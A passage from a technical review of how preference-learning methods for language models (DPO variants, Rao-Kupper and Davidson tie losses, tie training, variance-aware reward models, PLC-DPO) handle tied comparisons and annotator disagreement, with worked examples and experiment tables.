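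In the last experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu used Llama and Qwen to judge whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen 3,553. They then trained Pythia-2.8B on sets with different shares of tied pairs, once with ordinary DPO and once with the Rao-Kupper loss at θ = 5. Whichever of the two labelling models had not labelled the ties compared the results. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties grew, and its lead was clearest when every pair was tied. With Llama's labels, it won more than half the time once ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly worse with Qwen's labels, perhaps because Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties.

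In the all-ties result, the tie-aware model should barely have changed during training, because every margin starts at zero in DPO. Ordinary DPO was trained on the winners that annotators had originally picked in those same pairs. The tie-aware model's better performance suggests that learning from forced choices between similar responses can be worse than not training at all, but it does not show that the model learned anything from the ties.

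### Translation, summaries and arithmetic

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models on the same data where adding close pairs with a named winner had made DPO worse. The language models were BLOOMZ-mt-7b for translation and Pythia-2.8B for summaries. For translation, they used BLEURT, an automatic score, both to identify the ties and to measure the final quality. For summaries, they treated the pair with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model as the tie for each prompt.

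With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, adding the ties no longer reduced performance in these tasks. Both versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the starting model.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could tell ties from clear preferences, using 3,980 new translation pairs of each kind. They put each model's margins into the Rao-Kupper formulas and took the most likely outcome as the model's answer. Always answering "tie" would be correct 50% of the time.

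| Training (β = 0.1) | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

The Davidson loss scored 73.8% overall with its own formulas. Higher values of β, which hold the model closer to its starting point, made every version less accurate.

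The margins show why DPO on clear pairs recognised so few ties. Its margins on tied pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13 corresponds to near certainty that one response is better, so the model was extremely confident about pairs that were almost identical in quality. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3. These smaller margins on tied pairs would help anyone who uses margin size as a measure of confidence, even if the translations were no better.

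The NeurIPS 2025 version of the work added two experiments in which the tie-aware losses did improve performance. In Chinese-to-English translation, Chen and colleagues counted a pair as tied when automatic metrics disagreed about the winner. Both tie models beat DPO on every metric. Such pairs are closer to incomparable than equal, and a loss that restrains the model suits them better than one that trains it toward an arbitrary winner.

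The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of them before preference training. When all eight of the model's attempts at a problem were correct, two were chosen at random to form a tied pair. Training on these ties gave better results than DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model keeping more of its correct answers. That fits the idea of ties as a brake, since they discourage the model from changing how it solves problems it already gets right.

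### TODO and the effect of an offset

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also put the Rao-Kupper model into DPO. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scores responses for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and counted equal scores as ties. For example, two answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5 and gave the same facts in a different order, but standard versions of the dataset still list one as the winner.

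They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, with ties replacing 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the clear preferences. Models trained with *TODO* were consistently more accurate than DPO models at picking the better response, both on 1,500 held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on Reward Bench, a separate test of preference judgements. They also did better on MT Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo grades conversations, and on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. The held-out UltraFeedback pairs included no ties, so that test did not measure whether the models could recognise ties.

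*TODO* also beat DPO when the training data contained no ties. Its loss is then −log σ(m − α), so the winner's lead m must be larger by α to reach the same loss as in DPO. Chen and colleagues point out that an existing method, DPO with an offset, does the same thing. Some of *TODO*'s advantage therefore comes from the offset rather than the ties. Guo and colleagues suggest that the offset makes training less sensitive to noise in pairs with narrow margins.

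### Both good or both bad

Two accurate explanations of why the sky is blue could tie, and so could two that wrongly say it reflects the sea. In both cases, the difference between the two rewards should be zero. The Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models depend only on this difference, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet a developer would want the chatbot to write the accurate explanations more often and the wrong ones less often.

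*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at ICML 2026, separates ties into "both good" and "both bad". Its losses steer the language model towards high-reward responses and limit updates from unreliable pairs. The distinction matters especially in DPO, where an ordinary tie preserves the starting model's behaviour. This is useful when both responses are correct, as with the arithmetic solutions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but has no obvious benefit when both are wrong.

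Annotators need carefully designed labelling options to distinguish ties from unclear cases. The "both bad / cannot judge" option in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* covers wrong answers, malformed answers and items that nobody can judge reliably, so a developer could not safely treat everything with that label as bad.

*When Labelers Stay Silent* found that small models allowed to declare ties provided better training labels than larger models or human experts who had to choose a winner. An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a small model detects a difference in 60 of 100 pairs and picks the better response in 54 of them. If it has to guess on the other 40, it gets about 20 right, for 74% overall. A larger model detects a difference in 80 pairs, picks correctly in 72, and guesses about 10 of the other 20 right, for 82%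 overall. If the small model can instead label its 40 uncertain pairs as ties, 90% of the winners it picks are correct.

If the larger model could declare ties, it would name 80 winners, also with 90% accuracy. The headline comparison changes both the annotator and the format, so it supports offering a tie option but gives no reason to prefer small annotators to large ones.

### One threshold for everyone

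The Rao-Kupper experiments all assume the same threshold for every annotator and prompt, which is hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues' painting specialists, for example, varied widely in how often they declared ties. Thresholds probably differ between prompts too, since a small error matters more in a dosage than in a poem.

A wrong threshold can distort the margins as badly as ignoring ties. Suppose a developer sets θ = 2 for two annotators, but one never declares a tie (θ = 1) and the other declares one for half of all pairs of equally good responses (θ = 3). The first judges all the science prompts and the second all the poetry prompts. A true margin of 1 is then estimated as 1.41 for science and 0.78 for poetry, so the reward model learns that quality differences matter more in science. Dividing all the prompts between the two annotators at random would give 1.03 for both subjects. Random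 assignment therefore removes most of the distortion when the threshold varies between annotators, but not when it varies between prompts.

The replies in the literature mostly concern the threshold's value. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time and found that this worked without tuning, though they expect tuning to help. Guo and colleagues used α = 0.5, which implies that equal responses tie about a quarter of the time. They found that performance changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.8, which corresponds to tie rates from 5% to 38%. This makes choosing a value easier, but it also suggests that the gains don't depend on describing annotators' behaviour accurately. Similarly, Liu, Ge and Zhu got their best results with θ = 5, which implies that two-thirds of equal pairs tie, although their labelling models called at most about 2% of all pairs ties.

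Other methods let the tendency to tie vary. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair is really a tie and reduces the update accordingly. On UltraFeedback, this estimate was higher for the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps than for the fifth with the largest. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) models the features that a language model mentions when it compares two texts. Each feature has its own baseline chance of being mentioned, and not mentioning a feature counts as evidence that the texts differ little on it. The formula for the probability that a feature is not mentioned has the same form as Davidson's formula for a tie, with a different ν for each feature. A developer could similarly give each annotator a threshold, if each had judged enough pairs to estimate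 it.

### Where the tie labels came from

Almost none of the ties in these experiments came from people. Liu, Ge and Zhu used language models' answers, Guo and colleagues used equal GPT-4 scores, and Chen and colleagues used small gaps in automatic scores, disagreements between metrics and pairs of correct solutions. Ties based on small score gaps also suit a threshold model, which assumes that ties occur when a measured difference is small. Neither the Rao-Kupper model nor the Davidson model accounts for other reasons people declare ties, such as missing knowledge or incomparable responses.

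Liu, Ge and Zhu call this the main limitation of their work, saying that human datasets with ties are scarce and expensive to produce. Chen and colleagues reply that in 2024 no substantial preference dataset had annotated ties, because guidelines usually told annotators to pick a winner. They add that this practice has probably made human preference data fit the Bradley-Terry model more closely than it otherwise would, which would bias any comparison on existing data against tie models. A test on human ties was still possible, because Chatbot Arena's voters had been declaring draws since before either paper appeared. However, those voters follow no guidelines, and two of them seldom judge the same pair.

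## The case for using ties to show a reward model what to ignore

A tie can provide information about any feature on which two responses differ, as well as about the responses themselves. Suppose two explanations of why the sky is blue are equally good, but one is 200 words longer. If a reward model scores the longer one higher, it is rewarding length. Training it to score the two equally makes length count for less, which also changes the scores of other responses.

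Length here is a spurious feature, a property that correlates with better responses in the training data but does not make them better. Formatting and agreement with the user can also be spurious. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model trained on ordinary preference data will still give weight to such features, however much data a developer collects. Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. For each tie, the developer either picks the winner at random or enters the pair twice, once with each response as the winner. On average, these labels have the same effect as a target of 0.5, so the new part of the method is which pairs the developer adds and why.

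### Why strict preferences leave weight on length

Take a reward model that scores responses on only two features, accuracy and length. For a strict preference, meaning a pair with a named winner, let a be the winner's accuracy minus the loser's, and l the same difference in length. The winner's margin is

m = w_a·a + w_l·l

where w_a and w_l are the weights that training adjusts. The loss is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to w_l is −(1 − σ(m))·l. Both weights start at zero, where 1 − σ(m) is ½, so the first training step changes w_l in proportion to the average of l. If winners tend to be longer, the model starts rewarding length immediately.

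Further training could in principle undo this. For small margins, 1 − σ(m) is close to ½ − m/4. Substituting that and setting the average slopes to zero gives two equations, in which E stands for the average over all strict pairs:

E[a²]·w_a + E[al]·w_l = 2E[a]

E[al]·w_a + E[l²]·w_l = 2E[l]

Solving them for the length weight gives

w_l = 2(E[a²]E[l] − E[al]E[a]) / (E[a²]E[l²] − E[al]²)

A reward model can put weight on length because winning responses are longer on average (E[l] is not zero) or because length and accuracy are correlated (E[al] is not zero).

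Suppose half the pairs have an accuracy gap of one point and half a gap of three. The more accurate response is 100 words longer in 80% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest. Annotators ignore length and choose the more accurate response 70% of the time, whatever the gap. Measuring length in hundreds of words, the averages are E[a] = 0.8, E[l] = 0.24, E[a²] = 5, E[l²] = 1 and E[al] = 1.2. The accuracy weight comes to 0.288 and the length weight to 0.135. (Minimising the loss without the approximation gives 0.31 and 0.14.)

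The reward model gives length some weight here even though no annotator cared about it. If the model used accuracy alone, it would predict that the more accurate response wins 58% of the time when the accuracy gap is one point and 72% when it is three, but the true rate is 70% in both cases. The more accurate response is usually longer at either gap, so giving length some weight improves the fit.

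Moya and colleagues prove a general version for any number of features, with four main assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- Changing a spurious feature alone would not change which response people prefer.
- Margins stay well below 1, so that the approximation holds.
- No feature is an exact combination of the others.

They conclude that spurious features "generically" get some weight if they differ on average between winners and losers, or if they correlate with the features that determine true value. More data from the same source makes the estimate of that weight more precise but doesn't move it towards zero. So if the correlation changes once the model is in use, part of the resulting error remains even with unlimited data.

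"Generically" excludes cases in which the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. An important one is the Bradley-Terry model itself. If annotators followed that model with a reward of k times accuracy, E[a] would be close to kE[a²]/2 and E[l] close to kE[al]/2. The numerator would then be zero, and with enough data and training so would the length weight. The example avoids this only because its annotators are as reliable on small gaps as on large ones. Real annotators are unlikely to fit the formula exactly, and training that stops early can leave some of the initial weight on length. But how much remains depends on how far people depart from Bradley-Terry, which can't be determined from the theorem.

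### What the ties change

If ties now make up 30% of the training set, each with two equally accurate responses of different lengths, the length weight falls. At a weight of 0.135 per 100 words, a tie between responses 200 words apart has a margin of 0.27, and balanced labels pull that margin back towards zero.

In the equations, the ties add only to E[l²]. Their accuracy gap is zero, so they add nothing to E[a] or E[al], and their labels balance, so they add nothing to E[l]. The strict pairs' contributions all shrink by the same factor.

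| Training data | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Extra words that outweigh one point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 0.288 | 0.135 | 213 |
| 30% ties, 100 words apart | 0.300 | 0.084 | 356 |
| 30% ties, 200 words apart | 0.311 | 0.040 | 785 |

The accuracy weight rises towards 0.32, its value in a model that is not given length. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five useful and five spurious features, where adding ties moved the weights on the useful features most of the way to the values they would have had without the spurious ones.

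Their theorem on ties needs further assumptions. The tied responses must match in every feature that determines true value, and adding ties must not strengthen the remaining pressure towards spurious features. If the spurious features all vary equally and independently, both in the strict pairs and in the ties, the spurious weight falls to at most

α·λ / (α·λ + (1 − α)·s)

of its former size. Here α is the share of strict preferences, and λ and s are the average squared spurious differences in strict pairs and in ties. For the last row of the table, the limit is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 4), or 37%, and the actual figure is 29%. A few ties with large differences can therefore do as much as many ties with small ones.

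### Neural networks and hotels

A neural network has no separate weight for length that a developer could inspect, so Moya and colleagues tested the idea by reversing the spurious correlations after training. They mixed useful and spurious features through a fixed random network, then trained a small reward model on the result. When trained on strict preferences alone, the model chose the better option about 25% of the time after the reversal, well below chance. Accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy after the reversal rose to about 70% on the larger training sets, and accuracy under the original correlations did not fall.

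They then used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven spurious details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but tracked it almost perfectly in the 5,000 strict training pairs. The ties were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, with the winner chosen at random. In "informative" ties, one randomly chosen hotel had the best values for all seven spurious details and the other had the worst. In "non-informative" ties, the spurious details still followed quality, so they differed little between the two hotels.

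| Training data | Accuracy, correlations unchanged | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The non-informative ties account for more than half of the improvement under reversal, which is encouraging for developers who don't know which features are spurious. In a separate series of runs, making ties just 10% of the training set raised accuracy under reversal from 64.1% to 75.5%, and raising their share to 50% brought it to 86.4%.

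The models trained with ties saw roughly 2,100 extra pairs, but two results suggest that the extra data does not explain their advantage. In the neural-network experiment, 64 times as many strict preferences made almost no difference. In the hotel experiment, informative ties did ten points better under reversal than the same number of non-informative ties. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from the same model and task. A run with 2,100 extra strict preferences about hotels would have tested the effect of extra data more directly.

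Both experiments are artificial. A spurious correlation close to 1 is much stronger than the link between length and quality in ordinary preference data, so the gains on ordinary data could be smaller. Moya and colleagues call testing on natural preference data an important next step.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties affect the model much more than others, and training on all of them takes computation. In an October 2026 follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues first train a model on strict preferences alone. They then compute that model's margin on every candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction.

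Under the loss, a tie's push on the spurious weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is its margin, so ties with larger margins push harder. A large margin between equally good responses means that the model is relying heavily on something spurious. Training on a tie can occasionally increase that reliance, but this is less likely when the margin is large. If the spurious differences between tied responses follow a normal distribution shaped like the one in the strict pairs, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

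*Selective Tie Learning* compares this rule with picking ties at random, again measuring accuracy after reversing the correlations. The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a version of the hotel task and on a safety task. In the safety task, the safe response was always the preferred one, and during training it usually contained more copies of an emoji than the other response.

| Task | 500 ties picked at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
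|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 ties chosen by margin did better than 750 chosen at random. Choosing ties by estimating each one's effect from the model's gradients takes more compute, and it did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis.

The experimenters made the candidate ties in these tests by altering only the spurious details of a winning response, so the two responses in each tie were equal or nearly equal. When annotators declare the ties, a large margin might mean that one response is better and the annotator missed it. Selecting by margin would then favour the mistaken ties, and training on them would teach the model to ignore a real difference.

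### Why not break the near-ties?

If two responses are nearly equal, a developer could ask annotators to look harder and pick the better one. Correct choices would add a little information about quality. They could also reduce the weight the reward model puts on length, if the longer response won about half the time.

One problem is that better responses tend to be longer, so even correctly chosen winners will be slightly longer on average. This bias disappears only as the responses approach equal quality, and by then the comparison no longer carries information about quality. Close comparisons also take more work to judge. The most serious problem is that spurious features are most likely to corrupt judgements between responses of nearly equal quality.

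In the two-feature example, even a small bias in how annotators break ties does harm. Suppose they break ties between responses that differ in length by 200 words, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The length weight rises to 0.181, compared with 0.135 with the ties left out and 0.040 with balanced labels. Breaking the ties does more harm than leaving them out once annotators favour the longer response more than about 57% of the time. Any method of breaking ties, such as asking annotators for written reasons, would have to keep the bias below that level to improve on leaving them out.

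A developer who knows that length is a problem could instead collect pairs in which a short, accurate response beats a long, inaccurate one. Each of these pairs reduces the length weight faster than a tie does, but too many would make the model penalise length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a language model's factual knowledge, uses ties in a similar way. It labels every tie so that the response in the winners' usual style loses, and weights these labels to cancel the average difference in style. This does not remove the effect of a correlation between style and factual accuracy, so the method relies on limiting how far training goes. In the two-feature example, cancelling the average length difference and training to completion would push the length weight below zero.

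Balanced ties stop changing the reward model once it gives the tied responses equal rewards. They can also reduce the weight the model puts on features that nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied responses happen to differ in those features.

### Knowing that two responses are equal

The main objection to tie training is that someone must first know that the two responses have equal true value. If annotators could judge that reliably, spurious features would be less of a problem even without tie training.

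Moya and colleagues accept that developers can't observe true value and have to estimate it from imperfect judgements. They reply that a tie doesn't have to be exact, because it still works if the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious difference. The hotel ties were only approximate, and simulations with slightly unequal ties also reduced the spurious weights. It is still unclear how much inequality the method can tolerate.

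This reply works best when annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the spurious feature. Suppose instead that annotators overvalue length and declare a tie when one response is 200 words shorter but one point more accurate. Each such tie teaches the model that 200 extra words are worth as much as one point of accuracy. If such ties made up 30% of the example's training set, the length weight would be 0.141, slightly higher than with no ties, even with perfectly balanced labels.

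Tie training therefore can't correct a bias that remains in annotators' most careful judgements. But if annotators favour long answers when they hurry and mostly stop when they take their time, a modest set of carefully checked ties could reduce the preference for length that a reward model learned from a much larger set of hasty choices.

Annotators may also mark pairs they cannot compare as ties, which would train the model to treat responses as equal when they may not be. A safer way to get ties is to have a language model change the length, tone and layout of a response while keeping its content, and then ask annotators to check that the two versions are equally good. Annotators would still have to judge equality, but two versions of the same answer have fewer real differences to miss.

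## The case for keeping disagreement separate from ties

Suppose four annotators compare two explanations of why the sky is blue that differ only in wording, and all four mark a tie. They then compare a 50-word and a 350-word answer to another question. Two strongly prefer the short answer and two strongly prefer the long one. Averaging gives both pairs a soft label of 0.5, so a reward model trained on the averages cannot distinguish the tie from the disagreement.

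A majority vote does no better. It makes the sky pair a tie, but the length pair has no majority, so the developer has to drop it, pick a winner at random or record it as a tie as well. Only the individual labels preserve the difference. On a scale from −2 (strongly prefers one response) to 2 (strongly prefers the other), the sky pair's labels are all 0, so their variance is 0. The length pair's labels are −2, −2, 2 and 2, so their variance is 4.

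The sky pair should teach a reward model that the change in wording doesn't matter. Recording the length pair as 0.5 teaches the model that length doesn't matter either, even though all four annotators care a great deal about length and want opposite things. The 0.5 label is still a good forecast of how the next annotator will vote, but a poor guide to what any particular user would like.

### Telling a lasting split from noise

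*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot show why a vote is split. A 50–50 result could come from two groups with lasting, opposite preferences, from annotators whose preferences change from moment to moment, or from annotators who would all have chosen "tie" if the form had allowed it. Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help distinguish these cases.

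Asking the same annotators again does help. If two camps have lasting preferences, two different people often disagree but each person repeats the same answer. Saravanan and colleagues code the two answers as +1 and −1, and define τ as the variance between people's average answers. They show that

P(two people disagree) − P(one person's two answers disagree) = τ/2

| Cause of a 50–50 vote | Two people disagree | One person's answers disagree | τ |
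|---|---|---|---|
| Two lasting camps | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Changeable preferences | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Hidden ties, broken by coin-flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A tie option then separates hidden ties from changeable preferences. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out noise, personalising for groups whose preferences consistently differ, and asking for more information or abstaining when many people have no preference.

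They tested this only on simulated data, with 512 forced choices per pair plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 judgements with a tie option. Real pairs get far fewer labels, but the formula also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer could therefore estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is lasting by repeating one judgement on each of a thousand pairs. Annotators would need time to forget their earlier answers, because a guess that is remembered and repeated looks like a firm preference.

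*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the related point that some annotations reflect no underlying preference. It argues that developers should find out how far an answer reflects a real preference before deciding how to combine different people's answers.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Public datasets have usually included only one combined label per pair, so disagreement can't be studied. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, presented at ICML 2025) released the individual labels behind two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could mark one response as slightly or significantly better or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The paper treats a difference of one point as a slight preference and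 two or more as a significant one.

One study counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Part of the gap may arise because HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately, which tends to produce more ties.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

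| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

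Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. An underspecified HelpSteer2 prompt tells the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. In one response the chatbot introduces itself as the server, while in the other it shows a command prompt and waits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and interpretations, rather than annotators' mistakes, cause most disagreements.

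Three of the researchers checked the categories by independently labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the full set of causes for a pair was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was slightly higher, at 0.68 and 0.62, on a measure that gives credit for partly matching sets. With samples this small, any share in the table could be off by about ten points. The researchers also inferred the causes from the pairs, and an annotator may have had a different reason.

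Some disagreement is not worth preserving, because when some annotators miss an error in a response, the others are right. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that two of MultiPref's four annotators on each pair were crowdworkers and two were screened experts. The two groups often disagreed on individual pairs, although their votes ranked the six language models in the same order. A 2–2 vote could therefore set both experts against both crowdworkers. The experts' votes may deserve more weight on a physics question, but expertise is less relevant to how long an answer should be.

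### Reward models pick a side

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether ordinary reward models detect pairs on which annotators disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry models, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate training example. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, so the lowest possible value is 50%.

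| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

With majority labels, the MultiPref reward model favoured one response slightly more strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed than on pairs where they agreed. The effect was strongest when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Even when annotators agreed on a tie, the model gave the higher-scoring response an average 66% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.7. That figure is partly inflated because it always uses the higher-scoring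 response, so even margins scattered at random around zero would give an average above 50%.

Training on every label made the models less decisive about all pairs but barely separated divided pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref, a preference probability of 66.3% may be about right for a diverging pair, since a 3–1 vote is 75% and a 2–2 vote is 50%. But pairs on which no annotator opposed the majority got almost the same figure, 66.9%, which is the larger error. The margin therefore shows which response the model favours but gives almost no information about whether people are divided.

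A better-fitted margin would still be ambiguous. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note that a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A small margin could then mean that everyone finds one response slightly better, or that some people find it much better and others much worse.

### Rewards with a spread

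One alternative is to predict a range of rewards for each response. Zhang and colleagues' main model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the reward as normally distributed. The difference between two rewards is then also normal, with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators judging similar responses in similar ways. Its value is based on the share of annotators who called a tie, and it is used only in training.

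The model counts a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Both pairs from the opening example should have a mean difference of 0. If the sky pair's difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts 99% ties. If the length pair's difference has a standard deviation of 3, the model predicts 13% ties, 25% slight preferences and 62% significant preferences, with each kind of preference split evenly between the two answers. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to match the annotators' labels as closely as possible.

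For HelpSteer2, researchers trained a model to predict the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 scores for each response. A response counts as divisive if the model predicts that it is likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

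| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best AUROC gains are about 0.16 on each dataset, and the model with a mean and spread achieved its gain without losing accuracy. But the Bradley-Terry baseline scored below chance. Its divergence score counted a small margin as disagreement, and reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.542 on MultiPref, which reduces the gain there to about 0.07. A model with an AUROC of 0.615 is also too inaccurate for deciding how to treat individual pairs, though it could still help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

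This method needs the graded labels. Fang and colleagues prove that a model with a mean and a spread cannot be determined from winners alone, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. If two responses have equal means, the predicted win rate is 50% whatever their spreads, so the sky pair and the length pair again get the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 avoid this problem by giving the rewards a scale.

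Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each response, recording whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low one and a 16% chance of clearing the high one. Its reward must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. When they trained on MultiPref with threshold labels from an AI judge, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 71.7% for Bradley-Terry to 80.4%, but accuracy on a test of human preferences fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Since the AI judge also supplied new information about quality, the gain on RewardBench doesn't show that modelling disagreement helped.

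A normal distribution also has only one peak. For the length pair, the model's most likely difference is zero, which none of the four annotators reported. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this by sampling many rewards for each response from a model whose reward distribution can have several peaks. They found that these rewards had more distinct peaks when annotators disagreed more.

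### Correct, flipped or tied

*PLC-DPO* works from a single recorded winner per pair. During training, it gives each pair three weights, for the label being correct, flipped or really a tie. It takes the pair's current DPO margin m, in favour of the recorded winner, and computes z, the number of standard deviations by which m exceeds the recent average. In the paper's main settings, the weights are proportional to

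correct: c·e^(z/0.55)

flipped: f·e^(−z/0.55)

tied: t·e^(−|z|/1.15)

where c, f and t are fixed starting weights. If these are equal, a pair with z = 1 is 91% correct, 2% flipped and 6% tied. At z = −1 the first two figures swap, and at z = 0 each weight is a third.

*PLC-DPO* then uses the weights to mix three losses. The "correct" loss is the usual −log σ(m), the "flipped" loss is −log σ(−m), and the "tied" loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin m towards zero. The method blends this mixture with ordinary DPO, and counts the mixture more heavily when one weight is clearly larger than the others.

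To test the method on ties, its developers replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's training pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, naming a winner at random. They compared *PLC-DPO* with ordinary DPO trained on the same data, using a separate reward model as the judge:

| Injected ties | *PLC-DPO*'s win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 64.4% |
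| 30% | 68.5% |

*PLC-DPO* handled arbitrary winners much better, but the test doesn't show that recognising ties was the reason. In a separate experiment without injected ties, removing the tie weight lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip weight lowered it to 51.6%.

On data with 30% injected ties, a model trained on the original data gave ties an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for other pairs (an AUROC of 0.619). The flip weight separated the two groups slightly better, averaging 0.194 for ties and 0.127 for other pairs. The way z is calculated may explain this. Training usually makes the average margin positive, so a true tie with a margin near zero falls below average and looks partly like a flipped label.

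The developers also applied the trained model to MultiPref without further training:

| MultiPref pairs | Number | Average tie weight | Compared with unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 | – |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 | +11% |
| Mostly ties | 1,274 | 0.100 | +23% |

The order is sensible, and with thousands of pairs the differences from the unanimous group are very unlikely to be chance. But the average weight for mostly tied pairs is only 0.009 higher than for divergent ones. The gap between injected ties and other pairs was about the same, and there the tie weight ranked the two correctly 62% of the time. If the weights vary to a similar degree in MultiPref, they would distinguish ties from disagreements little better than that. *PLC-DPO* warns against reading the weights as calibrated probabilities.

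More accurate weights would not solve the underlying problem, because *PLC-DPO* has no category for a pair that annotators disagree on. It has to treat the length pair as a win for the short answer, a win for the long answer or a tie, and none of these describes the preferences of all four annotators. Giving such a pair a higher tie weight at least weakens the push towards an arbitrary winner.

### One chatbot and several tastes

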